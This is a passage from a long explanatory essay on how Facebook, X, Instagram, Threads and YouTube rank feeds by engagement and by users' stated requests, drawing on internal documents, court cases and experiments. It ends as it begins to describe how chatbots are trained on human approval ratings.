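This condition meant that fixes to MSI were judged by MSI itself. If the score was rising partly because people were arguing, any change that reduced the arguing would look like a loss. Facebook was more willing to move away from MSI when it hurt growth. In April 2018 the company found that the measure was reducing its number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September it was using a mix of MSI and recommended video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI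 was no longer an effective way to increase the number of visits.

Demoting harmful posts didn't always work either. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its systems classified as harmful, which was usually enough because the average score was a few hundred. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. A post with that score would stay at the top of the feed even after its score was halved.

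In September 2020 Facebook stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each. People had used them to push posts up the feed. After the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, it capped the weight on live video at 60, down from as much as 600. In August 2021 it announced wider tests of a feed that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

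### Facebook's answer

Facebook defended the change in *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a 2021 memo to staff. The company said research had shown that meaningful engagement with friends and family was better for people's well-being. It accepted that people were now more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views. But it argued that one company's ranking change could not explain the rise in American polarisation, because that rise had begun decades before social media existed and polarisation had fallen in several other countries where social media is popular.

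That is a good reply to the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarisation. But the memo doesn't rebut the narrower claim that the company's own researchers had made, which was that the formula rewarded outrage and that publishers and political parties were responding to it.

In written answers to the Senate that April, Facebook (2021) said that its app teams had goals for safety as well as engagement, and that it would not count a team as successful if engagement and problematic content both rose. The documents suggest that Facebook set this principle aside in some important decisions. They are also a partial record, written by employees who often disagreed with each other. A former member of Facebook's integrity staff, who work on reducing harmful content, warned in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* that outsiders can easily misread the documents because they don't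 know that employees habitually post and debate ideas internally.

### Turning the ranking off

If ranking makes people angrier, one possible remedy is to switch it off. A Facebook employee discussed this in a May 2018 presentation, "Is Ranking Good?", which Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. The employee wrote that usage drops immediately wherever Facebook switches ranking off, and that nearly all the evidence favoured ranking. But ranking also made it easy to have friends one didn't care about, since their posts would rarely appear, and the employee thought this discouraged people from sharing personal news.

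Guess and colleagues tested the political effects of ranking during the 2020 US election, in an experiment published in *Science* in 2023. They randomly assigned some consenting users to a chronological feed and left others with the ranked one. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook. They saw less uncivil content, which fits the complaint that ranking favours anger. But they also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes, including polarisation, did not change significantly.

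The blog post *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* highlights a finding in the study's supplementary material that the ranked feed showed people less political content from like-minded sources than the chronological feed did. This counts against the popular idea that Facebook's ranking isolates people from opposing views.

Critics later objected that the ranked feed in the study was not Facebook's normal one. Facebook confirmed in a 2021 memo that it used emergency "break glass" measures before and after Election Day, such as limiting the spread of live videos that might relate to the election, and that it kept some of them until February 2021. Measures that lower a post's ranking score should have little effect in a feed sorted by time. The ranked feed may therefore have compared better with the chronological one than it normally would, particularly on misinformation.

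The experiment is also a poor test of the 2018 change. Facebook had removed downstream MSI for political posts that spring and set the angry emoji to zero in September, so the users in the study didn't have the feed that Peretti and the Polish party had complained about. Switching some people to a chronological feed also doesn't change what parties post, because they still write for everyone else's ranked feed. The study is good evidence that changing one person's feed for a few months does little to that person's politics, but it can't show how years of rewarding comments affected political campaigns.

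### What Meta aims for now

Friends' content now makes up a small part of Facebook and Instagram, whose parent company has been called Meta since 2021. In November 2025 Judge Boasberg rejected the government's monopoly case in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. According to an AFP report on SpaceDaily, he found that Americans spend only 17% of their time on Facebook looking at friends' content, and 7% of their time on Instagram. They mostly watch short videos that an algorithm recommends. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that news has also become less visible on Facebook.

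Feiner, who covered the trial for *The Verge*, describes a 2021 presentation about an experiment that got people to share more original content. Time spent fell, people opened the app less often, and the MSI score went down, even though reviving original posts had been one of the aims of the 2018 change. The government's lawyer argued that the drop in use would be bad for Facebook because it could show fewer ads. A Meta executive suggested that users were missing posts they cared about more, such as those from a support group. The judge didn't have to settle the disagreement.

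The FTC also argued that Meta had underinvested in content from friends and family. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*, the judge was not persuaded that Meta's products had declined in quality and found that they had continuously improved.

In February 2026, Zuckerberg testified in a Los Angeles case about harm to teenagers. Block and Sulkin (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Courtroom Reckoning*, report that he denied trying to maximise the time people spend on the platforms each month, but acknowledged that Meta had sought to keep users on screen in the past. Mosseri, who now runs Instagram, once made teenagers' total time on the app a company goal. Zuckerberg's acknowledgement and Mosseri's goal show that Meta used to have time targets, but the denial is Zuckerberg's own account of what Meta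 does now.

That March, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* reports that the jury assigned 70% of the liability to Meta. In August, former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar testified in a separate trial in Oakland that the company's culture put user numbers ahead of child safety (Ruwitch 2026, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*). That case ended in a settlement, so there was no verdict on his claim.

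New Mexico has gone furthest. In August, Judge Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance that harmed children, and he ordered limits on teenagers' use (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). The state had also asked him to order changes to the algorithms, which it said created harmful feedback loops. He declined, according to Engadget's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*.

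In a separate New Mexico case, a jury found in September that Facebook had misled users about data privacy, its efforts against misinformation and hate speech, and whether it profits from such content. A judge set the penalty at $25 billion in October (Los Angeles Times, *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy*, 2026). The verdict concerns what the company told the public, not whether the 2018 formula made people angrier. Meta says it will appeal both New Mexico rulings.

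## What people click and what they say they want: experiments on X

Economists distinguish between *revealed preferences*, which are inferred from what people do, and *stated preferences*, which people report when asked. YouTube and Facebook both encountered cases where the two conflicted. Much of the independent research on this conflict uses X, because researchers can study the platform without the company's help. A browser extension can record which posts X shows someone, and users can switch between X's own ranking and a chronological feed of the accounts they follow.

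### Twenty tweets each

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023, when X was still called Twitter. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. This second set matters because people's choice to follow angry accounts could by itself give angry tweets a lot of engagement.

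Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order. For each one, they rated how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. If the tweet was political, they also judged its leaning and whether the author was hostile to the other side, and said whether it made them feel better or worse about each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

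The table shows how the ranked timeline differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Author's hostility to the other side | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of their own opponents | not asked | −0.17 |
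| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter had found in its own tests that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline. But when users were asked, they barely preferred its tweets overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological timeline.

Readers felt slightly happier with the ranked timeline, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had predicted that it would make readers happier and less angry, since a company wants its users to come back.

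A reader's politics could affect how angry an author seems, so the researchers also had the language model GPT-4 judge the tweets, with similar results. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey and more likely to be Democrats (56% compared with 43%). Rating twenty tweets one by one also differs from scrolling through a feed, where a few striking posts may matter more than the average.

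### A calmer feed with fewer opponents

The researchers also used the answers to build a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see. They broke ties at random. The tweets in this timeline were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those Twitter's ranking chose, and they made readers happier. This result doesn't show that a platform could do as well, because a platform would have to predict most of the answers.

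The timeline also had a drawback. Nearly all the fall in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets from the other side, and nearly all the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. Readers' opinions of the two sides were not significantly different after reading this timeline than after reading the tweets Twitter had ranked highest.

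Ranking by stated preference could therefore show people fewer views they disagree with. Milli and colleagues point out that they had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement. People might welcome polite posts from the other side if there were more of them. An earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues found the opposite for race and religion, where ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own group. People may favour their own political side more deliberately than they favour their own race or religion.

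The researchers avoided much of the problem with a small change to how they ranked tied tweets. Many tweets tied because people could only answer yes, no or indifferent. When the researchers ranked the non-hostile tweets first within each tie, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. They never ranked a tweet above one that the person had said they preferred.

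### How a longer visit can be a worse one

The audit doesn't explain why people would spend more time on a feed they don't prefer. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) suggests an explanation that holds even if the platform isn't greedy. It compares the user to a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. A kind host might refill the bowl even though the guest hoped someone would take it away.

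Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a considered self. After each post or video, the impulsive self moves on to the next one with probability *p*. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − *q* after each item. Each item also takes up time the person could have spent on something else, worth *W*.

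The considered self therefore wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. After that it gains nothing, but it can't leave until the impulsive self loses interest, which takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. This gives

average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The considered self can foresee all this, so if the net benefit would be negative, the person doesn't visit at all.

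Suppose *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9. The person wants ten items on average, and each is worth 0.5 more than the alternative, for a total benefit of 5. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content harder to put down.

| Chance that the impulsive self continues (*p*) | Unwanted items per visit | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
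| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9, if the person visited | 0 | 0 |

Engagement rises while benefit falls, until the person quits. At *p* = 0.9 a visit would have a net benefit of 5 − 9 = −4, so the person stays away. A platform that judged its success by session length would see steady improvement until the person suddenly left.

The platform can't detect the problem from session length, because better content also makes sessions longer. If the platform improved its content so that people wanted 14 items instead of 10, and *p* stayed at 0, sessions would also last 14 items, but the net benefit would be 7 instead of 1.

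Making content more tempting isn't always bad, since a gripping video may also be a good one. Suppose *v* rises with *p*, so that *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*. The benefit then grows from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, falls to 4.2 at *p* = 0.8, and would be slightly negative at 0.9. Engagement is therefore a good guide to the user's benefit only when *p* is low. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in both cases, the *p* that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

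The result depends on treating the considered self's preferences as the person's real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues state this view openly, but someone could reasonably reply that an evening of silly videos was worth having even if it wasn't planned. The model also assumes that people know how much they will overindulge. Someone who underestimated it would keep visiting even though it left them worse off, and the platform would never get the warning that a sudden departure provides. The model shows that a well-meaning platform can harm its users by maximising engagement, but not how often this happens.

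### One button worth trusting

Platforms have far more records of behaviour than survey answers, so it would help to know how strongly each action indicates that someone valued a post. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) presents a way to estimate this and applies it to Twitter notifications, using three days of data from millions of users. Belli worked at Twitter, Milli was an intern there and Hardt was a paid consultant.

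The method starts from an *anchor variable*, a rare signal that the designers trust. They chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. "Like" would have been a worse anchor, because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

A simplified example shows how the anchor helps. Suppose people press the button on 2% of the notifications they don't value and on none of those they do. Then, for any other behaviour,

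share not valued = rate of button presses with that behaviour / 2%

If people press the button on 0.7% of the notifications they click, then 0.7/2, or 35%, of clicked notifications were not valued, and 65% were. If they press it on 0.1% of the notifications they reply to, then 95% of those were valued. The designers do not have to set by hand how much a click or a reply should count.

The full method makes three assumptions about the anchor. First, the chance that someone presses the button depends on whether they value the notification, whatever else they have done. Second, no other behaviour depends on pressing it, which is reasonable because pressing it is usually the last thing someone does with a notification. Third, once someone has pressed it, knowing what they did beforehand does not change the estimate of whether they valued the notification. This third assumption holds if nobody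 ever presses the button on a notification they value.

The designers also have to specify which behaviours depend on which others, and mistakes can ruin the results. In the simplest version, the behaviours were related only through their link to value, and this produced negative probabilities for almost everything. A second version included the rule that people must open a notification before they can reply, but in that version most behaviours, including clicks, counted as signs that people did *not* value what they saw.

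The researchers realised that people often click on a notification to find out what it is before pressing "See less often". Suppose that after clicking, people press the button on 4% of the notifications they don't value, instead of 2%. Then the same 0.7% rate means that only 17.5% of clicked notifications were not valued. Once the model allowed for this, the estimates looked sensible. A click raised the estimated probability that a person valued a notification from 0.5 to 0.65, while watching a video raised it to 0.77, following a link to 0.84 and replying to 0.93.

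The model also learned from combinations of behaviour. If someone opened a notification from their phone's home screen and then used the app for a long time, the probability was 0.91. It was only 0.64 if they were already in the app when they clicked, presumably because they might have stayed anyway. An ordinary weighted sum would give the long visit the same weight in both cases.

The estimates also depend on the crude assumptions that people valued none of the notifications Twitter had sent at random and half of those its algorithm had chosen. The researchers call this part of the method heuristic and warn that an algorithm trained to get clicks will get more of them for reasons unrelated to value. They sensibly declined to judge a measure of value by whether it raised engagement, but they instead checked whether the results matched their expectations. They suggest comparing the estimates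 with survey answers, which would be a much stronger test.

### What a reply is worth

The high estimate for replies is the most open to doubt. People who reply in anger may rarely press "See less often", perhaps because they would rather argue. If so, the method will count their replies as signs of value.

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence that people do reply to things they object to. The researchers surveyed 715 American X users in September and October 2024 about their personal values, using a psychological theory of 19 basic values such as tradition and caring. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from accounts these people followed. The researchers then correlated each person's ranking of the values with how common each value was in those posts and with how strongly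 X's algorithm promoted it. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and −1 the reverse.

The posts matched people's values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the correlation between people's values and those the algorithm promoted was −0.15, so it tended to favour values that people ranked lower. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a repeat of the study, the correlation was slightly positive for Republicans and still negative for Democrats (−0.20).

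The researchers also recorded what people did on X over the next 24 hours. The posts people liked and reposted fitted their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats reply to posts they disagree with, that the algorithm treats these replies as signs of interest, and that X then shows them more such posts.

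This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The researchers analysed only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement. They didn't test whether replying causes the algorithm to promote such posts, though they say this should be tested.

X's published code gives replies much more weight than likes. Epstein and colleagues, citing the 2023 version, say a reply could count up to 27 times as much as a like. Other readers of the code have reached different ratios, but in all of them one reply outweighs several likes.

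Milli and colleagues note in their audit that in April 2023 X ranked tweets using predictions of ten types of engagement, including replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. The current score is still a weighted combination of predicted engagement. If the system predicts only whether someone will reply, a friendly reply and a furious one count equally.

The penalties for likely blocks and reports only partly make up for this, because many users may dislike a post without doing either. Readers also can't confirm from the published code which weights X is using on a given day.

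### The case for trusting behaviour

Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more than surveys. What people say they want may not predict what they do, and they may give the answers they think they ought to give. A feed built on their answers could end up full of articles that people say they value but don't read.

People also describe their interests incompletely. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, compared stated interests with clicks in a mobile news app from January to June 2026. For 77% of the 698 users, the category they clicked most often was one of their stated interests. Randomly swapping the lists of interests between users would still have given 62%, because many people like the same popular categories.

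Park also measured how far each person's stated interests overlapped with their three most-clicked categories. The measure divides the number of categories on both lists by the number on either. If someone chose politics, sport and technology but mostly clicked on politics, crime and weather, the lists would share one category out of five, for an overlap of 0.2. The average overlap was 0.23, compared with 0.16 for swapped lists. It was 0.30 among people with at least five clicks, so part of the mismatch comes from too little data. Park concludes that stated interests are "informative but incomplete".

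The clicks in this study are incomplete evidence too. About 65% of them came from parts of the app that display headlines, so they partly reflect which stories were easy to see. On days with a recorded list of recommendations, only 11% of clicks were on articles in that list. The app also didn't record whether people read the articles they opened.

People's clicks may differ from their stated interests because they forgot to mention a topic, such as weather, or because they clicked on junk and regret it. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, describe the second kind of mismatch. They surveyed and interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality content but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The participants blamed the algorithms, which they said put engagement ahead of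 quality.

Kim and colleagues asked participants to design a news feed for an invented person, so that they would be less tempted to give answers that made themselves look good. The participants prioritised qualities such as accuracy and diversity, but also included posts that this person would find entertaining or relevant. They considered the results better and more satisfying than a feed designed to maximise engagement. But nobody had to use these feeds, and people may choose more virtuously for someone else than for themselves. The researchers also excluded four people whose stated and revealed preferences matched, so the study can't show how common the mismatch is.

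Neither study supports ignoring behaviour or what people say. Park's results suggest that a feed limited to stated interests would miss many things people want, but Kim and colleagues' participants would probably object to a feed that treated every click as a request. A click log doesn't show whether a click reflects an interest the person forgot to mention or a lapse they regret.

Participants in the Twitter audit seem to have reported preferences they really had, rather than just trying to make a good impression. If they had only wanted to seem fair-minded, they would probably have rejected attacks on their opponents as well as attacks on their own side. Some may still have given answers that made them look better.

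### Changing what people see

In an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder real X feeds, moving posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes and hostility to the other party up or down. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that this affected *affective polarisation*, or how much people dislike the other party compared with their own. Milli and colleagues, who cite the same experiment in their audit, report that moving hostile posts down did not reduce how much people liked and shared posts.

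That should reassure anyone who thinks a less hostile feed would be bad for business. But platforms that sell advertising have an incentive to keep people on the site longer, and likes and shares don't directly measure time spent there.

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's ranking as a whole. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on well-being, as measured by a survey, or on affective polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the position of one kind of post, whereas switching feeds changes many things at once, so the two studies' polarisation results do not necessarily conflict.

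Switching to the ranked feed moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching it off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think the difference arose partly because the algorithm led people to follow conservative political activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those moved to the ranked one followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The same process might help explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in political attitudes when they switched off Facebook's ranking in 2020.

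It also complicates the Twitter audit, which used the chronological timeline to represent people's choices of whom to follow. If past recommendations influenced those choices, that timeline already contained some of the algorithm's effects, and the audit may have underestimated them.

In Piccardi and colleagues' approach, the designers decide which posts are harmful instead of relying on clicks or surveys, and some users would disagree with their decision. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what people said they wanted, attacks on their opponents remained about as common. A feed that demotes such attacks would overrule some of these people, much as YouTube overrules viewers who are satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat.

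## Feeds that take requests in plain language

Between December 2025 and October 2026, Meta and YouTube introduced controls that let people describe in their own words what they want to see. Older controls were mostly buttons such as "Not interested", which don't show whether the user objects to the subject, the speaker or the style. A sentence can be far more specific, but the platform still has to interpret it and decide how much weight to give it relative to the user's past clicks.

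### What people can ask for

Instagram launched "Your Algorithm" in December 2025 for Reels, its short videos. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* explains that users see the topics the company thinks they care about and can type in topics they want more or less of. Instagram later added the control to its Explore page and, in June 2026, to its main feed. But users can't ask for more posts from accounts they follow, as Bell (2026) pointed out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, or for fewer ads.

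Users of Threads, Meta's text-based network, had been jokingly addressing posts to its algorithm, which inspired "Dear Algo". Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) announced the feature in February. Users write "Dear Algo" in a public post, followed by what they want more or less of, and anyone who reposts the request applies it to their own feed. Some requests, such as those about a health worry, are awkward to make in public. In June Threads added "Your Algo", which lets users make the same kind of request privately, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026).

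Facebook got its own "Your Algorithm" in October. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) describes a page where users can manage their topics. Users can also tap "Interested" or "Not interested" on a post and then explain what was good or bad about it. Meta says recommendations respond within the same session.

YouTube launched Custom Feeds that month for English-language users in the United States, after testing a version with a single feed. Engadget's *Want more control over your YouTube homepage?* (2026) quotes one of the company's sample requests, "retro tech nostalgia: 80s commercials, vintage PCs, CRT glow". People can save three feeds, or eight if they pay for YouTube Premium.

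| Control | How long a request lasts | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Your Algorithm (Instagram) | Users edit a standing list of topics | Reels, Explore and the main feed |
| Dear Algo (Threads) | Three days | The main feed |
| Your Algo (Threads) | One, three or seven days | The main feed |
| Your Algorithm (Facebook) | Not stated at launch | The main feed and Reels |
| Custom Feeds (YouTube) | Until the user ignores the feed for 30 days | A separate feed next to the usual home page |

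### From a sentence to an order of posts

The companies have disclosed parts of how this works, and ordinary recommender design suggests the rest.

A language model first has to turn a user's request into something other software can use. "Less baseball until Friday" might become a record with a topic (baseball), a direction (less) and an end date. Meta says its models interpret the intent behind what people write, but the record format described here is an inference. Connor Hayes, who runs Threads, says in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* that the app rejects requests for content it doesn't allow or recommend, and for subjects with too few posts.

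The system then has to find the posts the request is about. Mosseri, the head of Instagram, described part of this in a June 2026 post, which Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reproduces. Ranking systems store each item as an *embedding*, a list of numbers like a position on a map, with similar items close together. People can't read these numbers, but a language model can now describe a cluster of items in words, such as "men's fashion". Users get these descriptions as a list of topics they can edit.

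Software can presumably also go the other way, by converting a typed request into an embedding and looking for posts near it. A standard measure of closeness is

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

where *a* and *b* are the two embeddings and the result is 1 when they point in the same direction. If a request sits at (0.6, 0.8), a post at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.96 and a post at (1, 0) has 0.6. Real embeddings have many more than two numbers, but near neighbours can still be different things. When a reporter for Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* tried Instagram's control, the recommendations adjusted quickly, but one clip labelled "snowboarding" showed skiing.

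Finally, the system has to act on the matches. It can search for more posts like them, filter them out, or raise or lower their scores. Custom Feeds are closest to a search. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *YouTube Gets A New Look* (2026), YouTube calls them "personalized saved searches that go beyond just keywords". Meta says it combines the text with what it already knows about the user, which sounds more like adjusting scores, though it hasn't published a formula. A simple one for a "less of this" request would be

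new score = usual score − *β* × match

where *β* is how much the request counts. In this invented example, someone has asked for less stressful news.

| Post | Usual score | Match | New score, *β* = 0.3 | New score, *β* = 0.6 | With a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming war video | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | removed |
| Report on the town council | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Baseball clip | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

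With the weaker setting, the war video stays at the top even though the system interpreted the request correctly. When Facebook halved the scores of harmful posts, some of them also stayed at the top.

The filter removes the war video, but the usual score still ranks the council report above the baseball clip. Meta's descriptions suggest that requests don't change its usual objective. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* lists a "Tune Your Algorithm" control, but describes models that help select "content you're most likely to engage with". Meta's *Instagram Threads Feed AI system* includes how likely someone is to scroll past a post among the predictions for Threads. Kumari (2026) likewise reports in *Tired of AI slop?* that Facebook's ranking systems still determine what people see.

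It is less clear how YouTube orders the videos in a custom feed. If it uses the same predictions as on the home page, a feed for winding down before bed would favour whichever relaxing videos keep people watching.

### "Less stressful news this week"

Both Ammon News and The Indian Express give "less stressful news" as an example of a request people might make to Your Algo. The phrase is grammatically ambiguous, since it could mean a smaller amount of stressful news or news that is less stressful. A platform could cut all news, look for calmer coverage of the same events, or remove the subjects that seem to cause the stress.

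Suppose a user's feed would normally contain 20 news posts this week. Eight are about a war, six of them alarming. Seven are about an election, two of them alarming, and five are about science, none alarming.

| How the platform reads the request | News posts | Alarming posts | Posts about the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Half as much news, cut evenly | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Calmer coverage of the same events | 20 | 0 | 8 |
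| Nothing about the war | 12 | 2 | 0 |

Someone with relatives in the war zone might welcome calmer coverage but be upset to lose the subject altogether. Someone tired of news in general might prefer half as much of it.

Calmer coverage is probably the hardest to deliver, because the software has to judge tone as well as subject, and enough calm reports have to exist. Removing a topic is easier, but here it also removes the two calm reports about the war. In June Mosseri said Instagram was still working on requests for moods, so its software might then have had to treat this request as one about topics.

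The other words are vague too. An election result can be stressful for one reader and delightful for another. "This week" could mean the next seven days or the days left until Sunday. Your Algo avoids that problem by having users choose a duration, whereas Dear Algo applies every request for three days.

Past behaviour can't establish what a user meant. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, points out that people may finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or because they are checking whether it is true. Trattner, who researches news recommenders, wants controls to distinguish between the source, the subject and the style of coverage. The interface should also explain how it has interpreted a request, with a line such as "Fewer posts about the war until Tuesday", and let the user correct it. A feed that guesses wrong causes only some irritation,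 whereas an AI agent that misreads an instruction may have acted on it before anyone notices.

### When people watch what they asked not to see

Trattner describes someone who spends two weeks reading everything about a serious illness while a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and both move on, but the feed may keep showing posts about the illness. The person could tell the platform to stop, but Trattner asks what should happen if their later behaviour conflicts with that instruction.

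Say a user asks for fewer disaster videos and then watches one about a flood to the end. The user may have changed their mind, lapsed or been interested in that particular flood. If the platform treats the request as one more signal, the user's viewing can gradually outweigh it. For example, if the request counts for −20 and each disaster video watched to the end counts for +1, twenty videos cancel out the request without the user being told.

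Trattner thinks a "show less" preference can adapt to the user's behaviour, as long as the platform makes that clear, but an explicit pause or removal should hold for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it. Trattner also wants people to be able to suspend one inferred interest without losing the others, and to be told what will replace it. A pause on recommended disaster videos needn't hide a newspaper the user follows or block a search for flood news.

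This seems right for pauses and removals. The user can lift a pause that the platform wrongly keeps in place, or search for the subject, but if the platform wrongly drops the pause, the user sees what they asked not to see and may not know why. A flood in the user's town is a harder case, and a platform that wants an exception for emergencies should explain it when the user sets the pause.

The current controls don't make this distinction clearly. Hayes says that engaging with a lot of what Dear Algo shows people should teach the main algorithm to keep showing it. A three-day request for *more* of something can therefore have a lasting effect, but a request for *less* has no obvious way to do the same, because people can't ignore posts they never see. After three days, the feed presumably goes back to following the old profile.

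Custom Feeds look better protected because they are separate. Keverenge (2026), in *YouTube is finally giving you more control over what shows up*, suggested that this separation could be their biggest advantage, since a passing curiosity would no longer affect a person's main recommendations. But YouTube warned in its help page for the earlier single-feed version that videos watched in that feed are added to the viewer's ordinary history and may influence the home page.

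Instagram also lets people reset their recommendations completely, but it then starts learning from their behaviour again and could bring back topics they wanted to stop seeing. In 2025 the European Commission recommended that platforms give minors permanent resets, and feedback controls that take effect quickly and last. These guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them when assessing compliance with the EU's Digital Services Act.

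### Why platforms keep using behaviour

Some of the reasons are practical. A person who asks for podcasts hasn't specified which ones, and few people want to write a paragraph about every subject. Meta (2025) says that basing the feed on people's activity lets it change with their interests, and that many people expect this. Mosseri argues that recommendations turn up things people wouldn't have thought to look for and help unknown creators find an audience. Stated interests are also incomplete, as Park found with news readers.

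Mosseri also says that a feed without recommendations would be dull, because friends now share personal moments in private messages and temporary "stories". He acknowledges that recommendations have taken some control away from people, and says that giving it back is in Instagram's business interest. But according to Leech's *How to train your algorithm*, he has also said that people use the app "a lot less" when a chronological feed is the default. Social Media Today's *Threads Expands Manual Algorithm Control Option* suggests that Meta made Dear Algo requests temporary because it would rather people relied on its own recommendations, which keep them engaged for longer.

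The practical reasons justify using behaviour to fill in what a request leaves open, such as which podcasts to show, but not to overrule something the person has made clear. The commercial reasons could still lead a company to do that. YouTube said on its help page that it was closely monitoring the effect of custom feeds on views, watch time and revenue. It also invited users to report badly interpreted requests, but a feed that gave people what they asked for and led them to stop watching sooner would look like a failure on all three measures.

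### Do the controls work?

Earlier controls have a poor record. In 2022 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used data from volunteers to test YouTube's feedback buttons, including "Dislike" and "Not interested". It found that people often kept getting the kinds of videos they had tried to stop.

There is much less evidence about typed requests. Meta announced Dear Algo and Facebook's new controls without giving any test results, and the Engadget reporter's experience with snowboarding is one person's informal trial. Piccardi and colleagues chose which posts to move in their experiment on X, so the experiment can't show whether a platform will understand a user's typed request or keep following it.

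Social Media Today expects few people to use the new controls, and thinks their main value is to reassure people that they could use them. It gives no figures to support this. Trattner also warns that better controls can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

Trattner proposes testing the controls over time by checking whether an excluded topic returns early and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline. The baseline matters because people tend to complain about a subject when they are seeing a lot of it. Suppose researchers randomly assign half of their volunteers to ask for fewer disaster videos during a flood, and that half's weekly average falls from 30 to 12. If the other half's average falls from 30 to 15 as the flood drops out of the news, the request has removed only three videos a week.

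## A helpful answer: training chatbots on human approval

A chatbot has to write its own answer, whereas a feed, even one that accepts typed requests, only chooses among posts people have made. Even a short question has practically unlimited possible answers, and nobody has a formula that scores them all for helpfulness. But most people can read two answers and say which they prefer, so developers collect these choices and train software to predict them.

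### From a choice between two answers to a score

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines how the company turns a language model into ChatGPT. Developers first train the model on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, the method Google's researchers used to reward satisfying recommendations. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated kinds of answer more likely.

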